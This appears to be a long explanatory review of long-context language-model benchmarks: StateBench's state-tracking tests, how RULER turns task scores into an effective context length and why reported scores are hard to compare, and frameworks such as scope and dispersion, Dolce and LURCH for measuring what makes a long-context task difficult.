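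The researchers made four versions of each problem, starting with a sequence that mixes swaps and overwriting. For the other three, they replaced each swap with an addition, a plain new value or a repetition of the first value, using one type of replacement per version. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same update positions. A problem can have up to 64,000 updates.

This design supports a stronger conclusion than most long-context tests allow. The models handled overwriting well in sequences with just as many updates, so neither the length of the text nor the number of updates explains their failure with additions and swaps. The tasks differ in how many earlier changes the answer depends on. The longest such dependency in StateBench is 21,300 steps for additions, 32,100 for swaps and zero for the two easier levels, compared with four hops in RULER's variable tracking.

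Commercial models had to write out the final values, so guessing would score close to zero. Smaller open models chose among five possible outcomes, so guessing would score 20%. The two largest of these, both 7-billion-parameter models from Ai2's Olmo family, did well when values never changed but reached only about 90% when values were overwritten. None of the open models beat guessing on swaps at any length.

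Some of the difficulty may come from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The researchers trained small models of several designs on StateBench problems with between 8 and 256 updates. Transformers did not fully learn swaps even at those lengths. Models with Gated DeltaNet, a design that carries a running memory from one token to the next, learned swaps perfectly at the training lengths but made mistakes on longer sequences. They handled the other three levels up to the full 64,000 updates.

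*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* supports the same conclusion with evidence from inside the models. It found that language models gather the relevant information at the end, once the question is clear, instead of updating a picture of the situation as they read. This method works well when the latest update is enough, but it is much less suited to a long series of swaps, where each step depends on the result of the one before. A model could get around this by writing out the intermediate values, but with tens of thousands of updates it would need a very long answer.

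It is less certain how much the harder levels matter in practice. The researchers examined short Python functions from CruxEval, a benchmark for understanding code, and measured the share of steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. That share was 8% in a typical overwriting problem from StateBench and about 75% in a typical problem with additions or swaps. The Python functions clustered at both extremes, so many of them resembled the harder problems in this respect. The researchers leave open how often such problems arise in other kinds of text, and a lease is unlikely to have 32,000 dependent amendments.

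Models can also struggle with shorter histories that contain traps. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best score for a model that read the full history was only 27.7%, although that model, GPT-5.4 Nano, is small.

StateBench also suggests that RULER's wording can make problems easier. It presents each problem in six formats, including integer code, instructions for painting cubes and edits to a spreadsheet. One format copies RULER's needles, placing sentences such as "One of the special magic numbers for hollow is: 9931280" between lines of an essay. The open models scored much higher on the same problems in this format than as spreadsheet edits. On the level where values never change, small models scored close to 100% in RULER's format and close to chance with the spreadsheet. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes its own experiments, repeated the comparison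 on 76 of these problems with a small public model, SmolLM2-135M, which scored 85% in RULER's format and 25% with the spreadsheet.

Any line about a variable gives the answer on that level, so reasoning can't explain the gap. The models may have been trained on more text like RULER's. StateBench's scores for open models are also optimistic, because they are the best of the six formats. RULER's own scores for variable tracking and word counting each come from one fixed wording, and Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge doing only preliminary tests of how much the wording matters.

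## How RULER turns task scores into an effective length

RULER results usually appear as one percentage for each input length, or as a single "effective length" such as 64,000 tokens. Calculating these figures from a model's answers involves several choices, some of which can double or halve the effective length.

### From one answer to an average

A model's score on one question is the share of the correct strings that appear in its answer. The task score is the average over a task's 500 questions at one length, and the model's score at that length is the unweighted average of its 13 task scores.

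Each prompt ends with the opening words of the reply. These discourage models from working out an answer in writing, which is partly why Hsieh and colleagues added them. They also told GPT-4 to give the answer directly, without any explanation. This probably matters little when the answer is one number to copy. But a person looking for the ten most common words in a long list would want to keep a tally, and the closest a language model can come to that is writing out its counts before answering. The 2024 scores mostly show what models could do without such notes.

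### The 85.6% threshold

The pass mark is 85.6%, the average RULER score of Llama-2-7B at 4,000 tokens. That is the full context window of this small model, which Meta released in 2023. A model's effective length is the longest tested length at which it beats that score. GPT-4, for example, averaged 87.0% at 64,000 tokens and 81.2% at 128,000, so its effective length is 64,000. Because each tested length is double the one before, GPT-4 could have dropped below the mark anywhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

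Hsieh and colleagues call the threshold "qualitative" and treat passing it as satisfactory performance. They don't argue that 85.6% is good enough for any particular use, and a model at that level still loses about one mark in seven. Passing the threshold means that the model handles the long input at least as well as Llama-2-7B handled a short one.

Base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants, have a lower threshold of 79.4%, the score of the base version of Llama-2-7B. Jamba, a base model from AI21 Labs, passed at 4,000 tokens with 81.2%, while GPT-4, a chat model, failed at 128,000 tokens with the same score. Effective lengths from the two groups are therefore not comparable.

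The published figures also contain an unexplained mismatch. The task-category scores for the chat version of Llama-2-7B combine to an average of 87.2%, not 85.6%. Raising the threshold by 1.6 points, to 87.2%, would halve the effective lengths of GPT-4 and GLM4-9B, a small Chinese model, from 64,000 to 32,000 tokens, and that of Microsoft's Phi-3-medium from 32,000 to 16,000.

### What the average rewards

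Each task has the same weight, but the categories have different numbers of tasks.

| Category | Tasks | Share of the average | Effect of a 10-point drop across the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle tasks | 8 | 61.5% | −6.2 points |
| Question answering | 2 | 15.4% | −1.5 points |
| Word counting | 2 | 15.4% | −1.5 points |
| Variable tracking | 1 | 7.7% | −0.8 points |

A model can pass while doing very badly at everything except finding text. To average 85.6%, its 13 task scores must add up to 1,112.8. Perfect scores on the eight needle tasks and the two question-answering tasks contribute 1,000, so the other three tasks need to average only about 38%.

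No model in the 2024 study came close to a perfect score on the question-answering tasks. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 74.1% at 128,000 tokens. But a model that scores 75% on those tasks and 100% on the needle and variable-tracking tasks needs only 31% on the word-counting tasks to pass.

Two models earned their published effective lengths despite low scores on word counting. GLM4-9B has an effective length of 64,000 tokens, although it scored only 58.3% on word counting at that length. Llama-3.1-8B passed at 32,000 tokens with 54.1% on word counting, down from 97.0% at 4,000, because its needle average of 99.6% made up for the loss. Llama-3.1-8B's effective length would mislead a developer who wanted a model to pick out common themes in a 32,000-token file.

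Giving the four categories equal weight would raise some models' effective lengths and lower others'. The threshold, which is Llama-2-7B's score, would be 80.3%. Llama-3.1-8B would miss it at 32,000 tokens with 79.6%, and its effective length would halve. GPT-4 would just pass at 128,000 tokens with 80.8%, and its effective length would double. Equal weights aren't obviously better, since variable tracking, a single task, would then make up a quarter of the score. But the effective length depends on the choice of weights, and Hsieh and colleagues give no separate argument for theirs.

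### The correlation study

The RULER paper does defend its division into four categories, which assumes that tasks from different categories reveal different behaviour. It checks this assumption by comparing 18 task versions, and in that comparison question answering and variable tracking fell into groups of their own.

The needle tasks and the word-counting tasks formed the other two groups, so the groups matched the four categories, although some tasks correlated moderately with tasks in other groups. Hsieh and colleagues then removed five versions that closely duplicated others in the same group, leaving the 13 in the benchmark. So the eight needle tasks were not all duplicates of one another, at least for the models of early 2024.

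This is a good reason to test all four categories, but it doesn't justify giving needle tasks eight times the weight of variable tracking. It seems to favour reporting four scores instead of one, because if word-counting scores don't follow needle scores, an average made up mostly of needle scores is a poor guide to word counting.

The study was also small, and Hsieh and colleagues call it preliminary. The same four groups might not appear with current models, because once nearly every model scores close to 100% on a task, the scores vary too little to show how that task correlates with others.

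### Two weighted averages

A pass mark is too crude for ranking models, so Hsieh and colleagues also combine the scores from all six lengths. They do this twice. One average gives long inputs more weight:

(1 × s₄ + 2 × s₈ + 3 × s₁₆ + 4 × s₃₂ + 5 × s₆₄ + 6 × s₁₂₈) / 21

Here s₄ is the score at 4,000 tokens, s₈ the score at 8,000, and so on. The other average reverses the weights, so the score at 4,000 tokens counts six times and the score at 128,000 counts once. GPT-4 gets 89.0% on the first average and 94.1% on the second.

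The two averages represent users who mostly work with long inputs and users who mostly work with short ones. Hsieh and colleagues say the ideal weights would come from data on the lengths people really use. In the average that favors long inputs, an input of 128,000 tokens gets six times the weight of one of 4,000, although it is 32 times as long.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 rank first and second whether short or long inputs get more weight. The weighting matters more for lower-ranked models. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B falls from fourth to ninth when the weight shifts from short inputs to long ones, while GLM4-9B rises from sixth to third.

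### The 2024 results

The table shows ten of the 17 models, with scores in per cent. The last two columns give each model's rank among all 17 under the two weightings.

| Model | Advertised window | Effective length | 4,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | Rank, long inputs | Rank, short inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | Over 128,000 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | 1 | 1 |
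| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 128,000 | 32,000 | 96.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 | 9 | 4 |
| GLM4-9B | 1 million | 64,000 | 94.7 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 3 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 | 32,000 | 95.5 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 5 | 7 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 64,000 | 32,000 | 95.6 | 90.9 | 84.7 | 31.7 | 11 | 9 |
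| Yi-34B | 200,000 | 32,000 | 93.3 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 77.3 | 6 | 10 |
| LWM | 1 million | Under 4,000 | 82.3 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 12 | 13 |
| DBRX | 32,000 | 8,000 | 95.1 | 63.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 14 | 14 |

At 4,000 tokens, nine of these ten models are within four points of each other. At 128,000 they range from 94.4% to zero.

A fixed threshold can hide how well a model performs on long inputs. LWM scores below the threshold even at 4,000 tokens, so it has the worst possible effective length. Yet it loses only 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, while Llama-3.1-70B loses 30 and Qwen2-72B loses 43. At 128,000 tokens, LWM scores 11 points higher than Qwen2-72B, so it would be the better choice of the two for inputs of that length, although Qwen2's effective length is 32,000.

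Hsieh and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between good performance on short inputs and a small decline on long ones. Comparing each model with its own score at 4,000 tokens would have favoured models that score poorly at that length, because their scores have less room to fall. Considering a model's scores at all tested lengths avoids this bias.

The rows also show whether a model's score declines gradually or suddenly. Yi-34B loses a few points with each doubling of length, whereas Mixtral-8x22B falls from 84.7% to 31.7% in one doubling, just past its advertised window. DBRX's score also drops sharply just past its window. Both weighted averages include scores from beyond the window, so DBRX's ranks partly reflect lengths its developer never claimed it could handle.

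A longer training length didn't guarantee a better score. Qwen2-72B was trained on inputs of 32,000 tokens and used a mathematical adjustment to handle longer ones, but in both weighted averages it ranked well above LWM, which was trained on inputs of a million tokens. Model size helped among three Yi models with the same training data and context window. The 34-billion-parameter version scored much better than the 6-billion one at 4,000 tokens, and its score fell less as inputs got longer.

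Every figure in the table is affected by two gaps that Hsieh and colleagues admit: they didn't control where the evidence appeared, and they tested few prompt wordings. They planned to add position control to the code. They also did little testing of fixed settings, such as the length of variable names and the number of different words in the lists. A change of wording that lowered GPT-4's score at 64,000 tokens by two points could halve its effective length. Kim and colleagues later saw a much larger drop after adding one sentence.

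### Scores reported in 2025 and 2026

Developers still publish RULER scores, increasingly for inputs far longer than 128,000 tokens. LLM Reference's *RULER* (2026) lists results from model cards and reports. Its highest score at 128,000 tokens is 96.8%, for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, and none of its ten highest entries is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The table combines scores from that list with figures for longer inputs from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), LLM Stats' *RULER 512K* and Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026).

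| Model | Input length | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 128,000 | 96.8% | NVIDIA |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 128,000 | 94.7% | MiniMax |
| A Qwen model with full attention | 128,000 | 93.9% | Qwen |
| A.X K2 | 128,000 | 92.7% | SK Telecom |
| A.X K2 | 256,000 | 86.6% | SK Telecom |
| MiniCPM-SALA | 512,000 | 87.1% | OpenBMB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1 million | 94.7% | NVIDIA |
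| Qwen-3.5 397B | 1 million | 90.1% | NVIDIA |
| SubQ Savant | 4 million | 92.6% | Subquadratic |

SubQ Savant, which Subquadratic released on December 2, 2026, has the longest input, at four million tokens, or roughly 10,000 pages. Its 92.6% score is Subquadratic's own figure and covers all 13 tasks. Subquadratic compares the model with four rivals on other tests but gives no RULER scores for them.

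Many of these models are designed to use less computation than a standard transformer, which helps explain why their developers chose RULER. In a standard transformer, every token can draw on every earlier one through a mechanism called attention, and the computation this requires grows with the square of the input length. More efficient designs attend to only some of the tokens (sparse attention) or compress the earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, as Mamba does. Both methods risk losing details, and a needle task tests for that directly.

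In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues tested two models that keep a fixed-size memory, a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and RWKV, and both did far worse than Llama-2-7B even within 4,000 tokens. The Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba layers with fewer attention layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) presents its RULER result at a million tokens as evidence that this mixture can still handle "long-context lookup tasks". *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the family's small model beat two rivals of similar size, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, across different lengths. "Lookup" fairly describes most of what the RULER average measures, but it is a much narrower claim than reasoning over a long document.

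NVIDIA's engineers also used RULER while developing Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA states that the training phase for long inputs contained no RULER-style data, but the engineers chose part of the training mix because it gave strong RULER scores without hurting results on short tests. Later fine-tuning included artificial tasks with up to 512,000 tokens, such as scanning a text in order and querying made-up tables. A model tuned with one test in view will probably do better on that test than on tasks its developers weren't tracking, though this doesn't make its score wrong.

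The base version of the same model does much worse on long inputs. Its score falls from 95.3% at 64,000 tokens to 86.2% at 256,000 and 76.8% at a million, 18 points below the finished model. The later training presumably accounts for much of the difference, though the prompts may also have differed.

### Why reported scores are hard to compare

RULER's prompts no longer have to supply the opening words of the answer. NVIDIA's evaluator catalogue has a chat version and a text-completion version of the benchmark for every length from 4,000 tokens to a million. When the opening words are left out, a reasoning model can write out counts and check them before answering. If a 2026 model beats GPT-4's old word-counting score, this may be part of the reason.

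Those notes can matter even for retrieval. In *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, Yu, Qi and colleagues found that models with nearly perfect scores on standard retrieval tests failed some basic cases, and that prompting them to reason in enough steps largely fixed this. NVIDIA's NeMo-Skills documentation gives scores for *RULERv2*, the harder successor suite. At about 128,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.0% with reasoning on and 85.5% with it off. But no fixed amount can be subtracted from scores to remove the effect of reasoning. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored almost six points higher than the ordinary version at 8,000 tokens and 2.5 points lower at 128,000. The two versions were trained separately, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences.

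The number of questions varies too. NVIDIA typically reports the average of all 13 tasks with 500 questions each, but its software lets testers change the tasks and the number of questions. The Qwen scores in LLM Reference come from 20 questions per task, or 260 in all. For a score of about 93%, the standard error from the choice of questions is at most about 0.3 points with 6,500 questions and about 1.5 points with 260. The same Qwen model scored 93.9% with full attention and 92.8% with sparse attention, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

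Some developers leave out tasks, which can raise the average score. OVHcloud, a French hosting company, reports a score for one of its models on the retrieval tasks alone, at 16,000 tokens. In the 2024 data, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 92.6% on the needle tasks at 128,000 tokens, compared with 77.0% on the full suite at the same length.

Rankings can also mislead when they mix averages over several lengths with scores at a single length. LLM Reference ranks Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE tenth, with 87.1%, and GPT-4 fifteenth, with 81.2%, but the first figure is an average over six lengths and the second is for 128,000 tokens only. GPT-4 is ahead on either basis, with 81.2% against 64.2% at 128,000 tokens and 91.6% against 87.1% on average over the six lengths. LLM Stats gives Nemotron 3 Super a RULER score of 91.7%, while LLM Reference gives it 96.8%, probably because the two figures refer to different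 lengths.

RULER's effective lengths have become less consistent. The official results table lists Qwen3-14B's effective length as more than 128,000 tokens, although the model scores 85.1% at that length, just under the threshold. A model with search tools can look for the needle without reading the whole context, so its score measures a different ability.

A fair comparison needs the same tasks, prompts, reasoning settings and number of questions at the same length. NVIDIA's comparison of Nemotron 3 Ultra with Qwen-3.5 at a million tokens comes closer to this than comparing scores from separate model cards, but NVIDIA made both Nemotron and RULER.

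### Whether the suite is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. RULER is nearly saturated at 128,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.4% in 2024, and the leading score in late 2026 is only 2.4 points higher.

The practical maximum may be lower than 100%, because the two question-answering tasks lower the average even on short inputs. In 2024 the best model scored about 82% on them at 4,000 tokens. A model with 80% on those tasks and perfect scores on the other 11 would average 96.9%, almost exactly Nemotron 3 Super's score at 128,000 tokens. Some newer models average above 97% at 4,000 tokens, so they must score above 80% on question answering. Still, much of the difference between the leading models probably comes from how they answer trivia questions from Wikipedia, and part of that difference may be due to memory or strict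 marking.

The pass mark has become even less useful. Nemotron 3 Ultra scores nine points above it at a million tokens, the full length of its window, so its effective length equals its advertised length. By the same rule, SubQ Savant's effective length is at least four million tokens. In 2024 the threshold exposed exaggerated claims about context windows. It is based on a small model from 2023, so it is unsurprising that it no longer does this for models like these.

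RULER still separates weaker and unfinished models. When NVIDIA tested several large base models at 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 91.9%, Kimi-K2 88.6%, Mistral Large 3 55.8% and GLM-4.5 zero. Length also still affects scores. A.X K2's score fell six points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. A developer who has just changed a model's attention mechanism can learn a lot from a test like this.

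Only the standard settings are close to saturation. The same program can produce longer variable chains, more distractors or word lists with smaller differences in frequency. Hsieh and colleagues mention that more complex settings led to much worse performance even on short inputs, but they left those results out of the paper. Harder settings would separate the strongest models again, but the scores couldn't be compared with any of those above.

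## What makes a long-context task difficult

RULER's published scores show how accuracy changes with input length. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, argue that length alone is a poor description of a task. Looking up one figure in a financial report and summarising a book may both involve 100,000 tokens of input, but success at the first reveals little about the second. Researchers who group such tasks by length end up drawing conclusions about one from results on the other.

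The paper also argues that the usual division into natural and synthetic tests is unhelpful here, because it applies just as well to short inputs. On this view, researchers need a vocabulary for what makes a task harder when the length stays the same.

### Dispersion and scope

Goldman and colleagues propose two properties that make a long-context task difficult. Scope is how much text is needed for the answer, and dispersion is how hard that text is to find in the input.

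Scope is the minimum amount of information the task requires. The paper doesn't specify a unit, so scope could be measured in tokens, sentences or table cells. Dispersion is higher when the information is obscured, for instance by unexpected wording, when unneeded text separates the pieces, or when the information appears in few places in the document. If a lease gives its expiry date on the cover, in clause 2 and in a schedule, a question about that date has low dispersion. A question about subletting has higher dispersion if the answer appears only once, in a clause about occupation that never mentions subletting.

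The paper illustrates the two properties with four questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City.

| Question | Scope | Dispersion | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the city's estimated population? | Low | Low | One short statement, easy to find |
| How many syllables does the article contain? | High | Low | The whole article matters, but there is nothing to search for |
| Did the mayor's election come before or after Hurricane Sandy? | Low | Higher | The two dates are in different parts of the article |
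| What makes the city prominent on the world stage? | High | High | Relevant facts are mixed with irrelevant ones throughout |

The last question is the hardest to highlight text for, because the article may not label any section as a reason for the city's prominence. The reader must judge whether each fact counts as one.

Scope and dispersion don't cover what the reader has to do after finding the relevant text. Someone who has found the two dates still has to compare them, and a lawyer who has found both clauses of the lease still has to notice that they conflict. A logic puzzle in a single paragraph, surrounded by filler, would be low in both scope and dispersion, but a model could still fail to solve it.

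### Where RULER's tasks fall

An appendix to the paper sorts dozens of benchmarks into high and low on each property, including all of RULER's tasks.

| RULER tasks | Scope | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Three single-needle tasks, three multi-key tasks, SQuAD questions | Low | Low |
| Four values, four queries, HotpotQA questions, variable tracking | Low | High |
| Common words and frequent words | Low in the appendix, but high for common words in the main text | High in the appendix, but low for common words in the main text |

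Seven of RULER's 13 tasks need only a little text from one place. Another four also need little text, but the model has to collect it from several places.

The paper contradicts itself on word counting. Its main text gives the common-words task as an example of the highest scope with low dispersion, like the syllable question, but its appendix classifies both word-counting tasks as low scope and high dispersion. An exact count requires the whole text, which supports the high-scope rating. But scope is the minimum amount of text needed, and part of the text is usually enough for a good score, which supports the low-scope rating.

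Either way, none of RULER's tasks is high on both, the combination that Goldman and colleagues consider most revealing about long-context ability. Few other benchmarks had such tasks. Book summaries came closest, but the available collections had texts of only up to 20,000 tokens. Goldman and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a shortage of coherent texts long enough to test context windows that can now hold the New Testament, and partly to the convenience of lengthening short tasks. They suggest using legal, financial and biomedical documents, where the needed information is often naturally harder to find, and tasks that combine data from tables.

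Goldman and colleagues call their chart of benchmarks "only an illustration that involves a good deal of subjective judgements", and they deliberately kept their definitions informal so that others could adapt them. Sorting tasks into just high and low also hides large differences. The four-key task and the haystacks made entirely of needles both count as low in dispersion, although the latter were much harder for Yi-34B.

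They also concede that retrieval remains useful. Many people only want to find a particular fact, such as when a lease expires, and a test of retrieval is relevant to them. The objection is to treating success at retrieval as evidence of a general ability to handle long inputs. That objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine RULER's needle scores as measures of retrieval.

### Dolce and the shortest sufficient excerpt

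*Retrieval or Holistic Understanding?* (Yang, 2024) replaced this kind of judgement with an experiment. Its method, Dolce, cuts a document into units, usually sentences, and gives a model excerpts of many lengths, often starting with no text. The question stays the same, and for most tasks the model may reply that it can't answer. If a few single sentences are enough, the question is mainly about retrieval. If only very long excerpts work, Yang classes the question as "holistic understanding".

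Dolce describes each question with two numbers. The first, λ, is the length of the shortest unbroken excerpt that contains everything needed. The second, k, is the number of separate places where such an excerpt occurs. If there is only one such place in a text of L sentences, a random excerpt of C sentences contains it with probability

(C − λ + 1) / (L − λ + 1), provided that C is at least λ.

If one sentence in a 500-sentence story holds the answer, a 50-sentence excerpt includes it 10% of the time. If the answer needs 20 consecutive sentences, the excerpt includes all of them 6.4% of the time, and excerpts shorter than 20 sentences never do. If ten different sentences each give the answer, a 50-sentence excerpt includes at least one of them about 65% of the time. The rate of correct answers at each excerpt length therefore indicates both λ and k.

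Real models also guess, make mistakes and answer from memory. Dolce treats each reply as coming from either a perfect reader or background noise, and finds the values of λ and k that best fit all the replies. For tasks with partial credit, such as summaries, λ is instead the number of separate pieces of information, and the perfect reader earns credit for each piece in the excerpt.

The two numbers put each question in one of five categories. The examples come from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

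| Category | Text needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable without the text | None | None given for QuALITY |
| Easy | A short passage, available in many places | Why someone might not want to live in the story's universe |
| Retrieval | A short passage, available in few places | What the text means by calling a character "unconscious" during language lessons |
| Balanced | A passage of medium length | Why one character would frame another for stealing an egg |
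| Holistic understanding | A very long passage, up to the whole text | Roughly how many sentences the story has |

Yang applied the method to 44 tasks from three benchmark collections, L-Eval, BAMBOO and LongBench, using Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer the questions. Among questions with right-or-wrong answers, retrieval questions made up 0% to 67% of a task and holistic questions 0% to 89%. Among questions with partial credit, the ranges were 0% to 29% for retrieval and 8% to 90% for holistic understanding. There is no overall figure for the 44 tasks combined.

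Factual questions about meetings ranked highest for retrieval. The tasks ranked among the most holistic included counting passages, working out what code does, identifying the first topic of a conversation and summarising government reports. Some tasks barely tested reading, because the model could answer many of their questions without the text.

RULER was not among the sources, and most of the texts were far shorter than 100,000 tokens. The result is mainly useful as a warning that two benchmarks may both be labeled tests of long-context understanding even when one consists largely of lookups and the other contains hardly any.

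Dolce's λ mixes the amount of evidence with the distance between its parts. For right-or-wrong questions, λ measures the length of the shortest unbroken excerpt that is sufficient to answer. If the evidence is two sentences 200 pages apart, that excerpt includes all 200 pages. The conflict between the two lease clauses would therefore probably count as holistic, although it depends on very little text.

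A question can also fall into this category because the text barely answers it. One example is whether the property company JLL has a larger market share in US leasing than in capital markets. The transcript gives neither share, but Yang suggests a reader might guess from hints such as the order in which the speaker mentions the two divisions.

Yang acknowledges that the boundaries between categories are subjective and that no human annotators checked the estimates. A second model, PaLM 2-S, agreed only moderately with the first on how to rank the questions, with a median correlation of 0.43 for λ and 0.41 for k. Dolce's results therefore probably depend partly on the model's ability and not only on the question's difficulty.

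### Measuring scope, spread and reasoning depth

*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, University of Edinburgh, 2026) separated the amount of evidence from its position and added a measure of reasoning. Its benchmark, LURCH, contains 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The questions concern financial reports, scientific articles, novels, chat histories, computer code and other material.

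The researchers began with 323,040 questions from 26 sources. They dropped sources that mainly test retrieving single facts, as well as questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without the document. They also excluded synthetic texts, which rules out RULER. They kept HotpotQA, but with full Wikipedia articles around the evidence instead of RULER's random paragraphs.

Every question comes with the passages that support its answer. If L is the length of the input in tokens and S is the total length of those passages, then

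scope = S / L.

The second measure also uses H, the distance from the start of the first passage to the end of the last:

spread = (H − S) / (L − S).

Spread is the share of the unneeded text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. Qin and colleagues call it "dispersion", but that word has a broader meaning in the 2024 paper, so "spread" is clearer.

Suppose an input of 100,000 tokens contains two relevant passages of 100 tokens each, with 80,000 tokens between them. S is 200, so the scope is 0.2%. H is 80,200, so the spread is 80,000 divided by 99,800, or about 0.80. If the two passages stood side by side, the scope would still be 0.2%, but the spread would be zero.

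Spread depends only on the outermost passages. Nine passages on the first page and one on the last have about the same spread as ten spaced evenly through the document. Wording also has no effect on spread, so a clause that shares no words with the question counts the same as one that repeats it.

Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step needs the result of the previous one. For example, one HotpotQA question in LURCH asks which of two films, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*, came out first. The two release years can be looked up independently, but the comparison needs both, so the longest chain is a lookup followed by the comparison, and the depth is two. A question about which of ten films came out first would also have a depth of two.

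By this definition, all of RULER's needle tasks have a depth of one, including the one with four queries. The invented question about the birthplace of Anna Holm, the film director, has a depth of two. RULER's variable tracking has a depth of five if the model follows the chain, but only one if it lists every name after "VAR". The lease conflict has a depth of about three, since the reader has to find the clauses, infer that a subtenant would occupy the premises and see that clause 88 forbids it. Depth counts steps regardless of their difficulty, so copying names from line to line can have a greater depth than spotting a legal conflict.

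### Which properties went with lower scores

Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Each model received the full document, worked step by step and answered every question three times. The average score was about 85%.

The researchers then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how several properties relate to the score at once:

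expected score = σ(task + model + β₁ × length + β₂ × scope + β₃ × spread + β₄ × depth)

The function σ keeps the result between zero and one. The task and model terms account for differences in how hard the sources are and how good the models are. The four properties enter as logarithms on a common scale, and each β measures how the score changes with one property while the others stay the same.

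The table shows the predicted change when a property rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile among questions from the same source. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval.

| Property | Predicted change in score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.66 points | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Scope | −2.14 points | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Spread | −1.10 points | −1.84 to −0.36 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 points | −2.35 to −0.85 |

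This supports the claim that length only partly explains a task's difficulty. Among questions of equal length, those with more evidence, more widely separated evidence or more dependent steps tended to get lower scores. Scope and depth mattered about as much as length, but the intervals overlap, so the table doesn't establish a ranking.

The figure for depth is probably too low. In eight of the 17 sources, depth was the same at the 25th and 75th percentiles, so those sources added only zeros to the average. In the other nine, the predicted fall was 3.02 points for depth, compared with 2.72 for scope, 2.12 for length and 0.77 for spread.

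The models also differed, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring 1.55 points higher on tasks with greater scope. This may be because the answer sometimes appears more than once in a larger set of evidence passages, which would make it easier to find.

Greater length lowered scores more when the evidence was far apart. Increasing length from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered scores by 1.13 points for questions with low spread and 2.01 points for those with high spread. The pattern for scope was similar, with a loss of 0.75 points at low scope and 1.64 at high scope. For depth, the difference could be due to chance. Qin and colleagues describe the decline with widely separated evidence as sharp. That overstates a two-point drop, although the comparison covers only the middle half of the lengths in each source.

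RULER's single-needle tasks have zero spread and a tiny scope at every length, and LURCH suggests that added length harms such questions least. If the same holds for synthetic text, a model that keeps its single-needle score at 128,000 tokens may still lose accuracy on questions whose evidence is scattered. Length also matters independently of how scattered the evidence is, since *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs lowered performance even when models could attend only to the relevant tokens.

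Moderate difficulties also added up. LURCH has 164 questions that are above the median for their source on scope, spread and depth but not in the top tenth on any of them. Models scored 5.4 points below their average for the source on these questions, compared with 2.8 points below on questions in the top tenth on one property and no higher than the median on the other two. Both figures are uncertain enough that the true gap could be much smaller.

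The regression, which adds the effects together, predicted most of the shortfall on the 164 questions, so there is little sign that the three properties make each other worse. The only hint was that models scored 8 points below average when spread and depth were both high. But 62% of those questions came from SciTrek, in which models count, sort and compare details across scientific articles. Without SciTrek, the extra loss from high depth at high spread shrank from 6.7 points to 0.8.

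### How much the measurements explain

These results are all associations. Qin and colleagues did not retest the same question with its evidence moved around within the document, so questions with high spread may be harder for some other reason, such as less obvious wording. The researchers suggest changing the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and reasoning fixed. A synthetic benchmark is well suited to this because a program places every sentence. RULER's code could vary spread at a constant length. This is a good reason to keep such tests even if the aim is to understand performance on real documents.

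The depth figures are rough. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each mapped out the reasoning for every question, and they agreed on its depth in 65.6% of cases. Most disagreements were by a single step, which is a large difference for the 35% of questions that have only one step. Two human auditors compared the maps for 40 questions. When the depths differed, one auditor usually preferred Gemini's map, while the other mostly found both acceptable. The published analysis uses only Gemini's maps. Such errors tend to make a real effect look smaller, so depth may matter more than the regression suggests.

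The selection of questions may also have hidden some of the effect. Where a source did not mark its own evidence, the researchers kept a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly in all three attempts from the evidence passages alone. This check confirms that the passages are sufficient, but it also removes questions that are too hard for that model even with the evidence, where reasoning is most likely to be the obstacle.

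Scope, spread and depth also explain little of the variation in scores. Adding all three to a regression that already included the source, the model and the length reduced prediction error by only 0.58%. The source alone reduced the error far more, by 4.51% compared with predicting the same score for every question. Sources differ in subject, wording, answer format and the difficulty of individual steps, and LURCH measures none of these directly.

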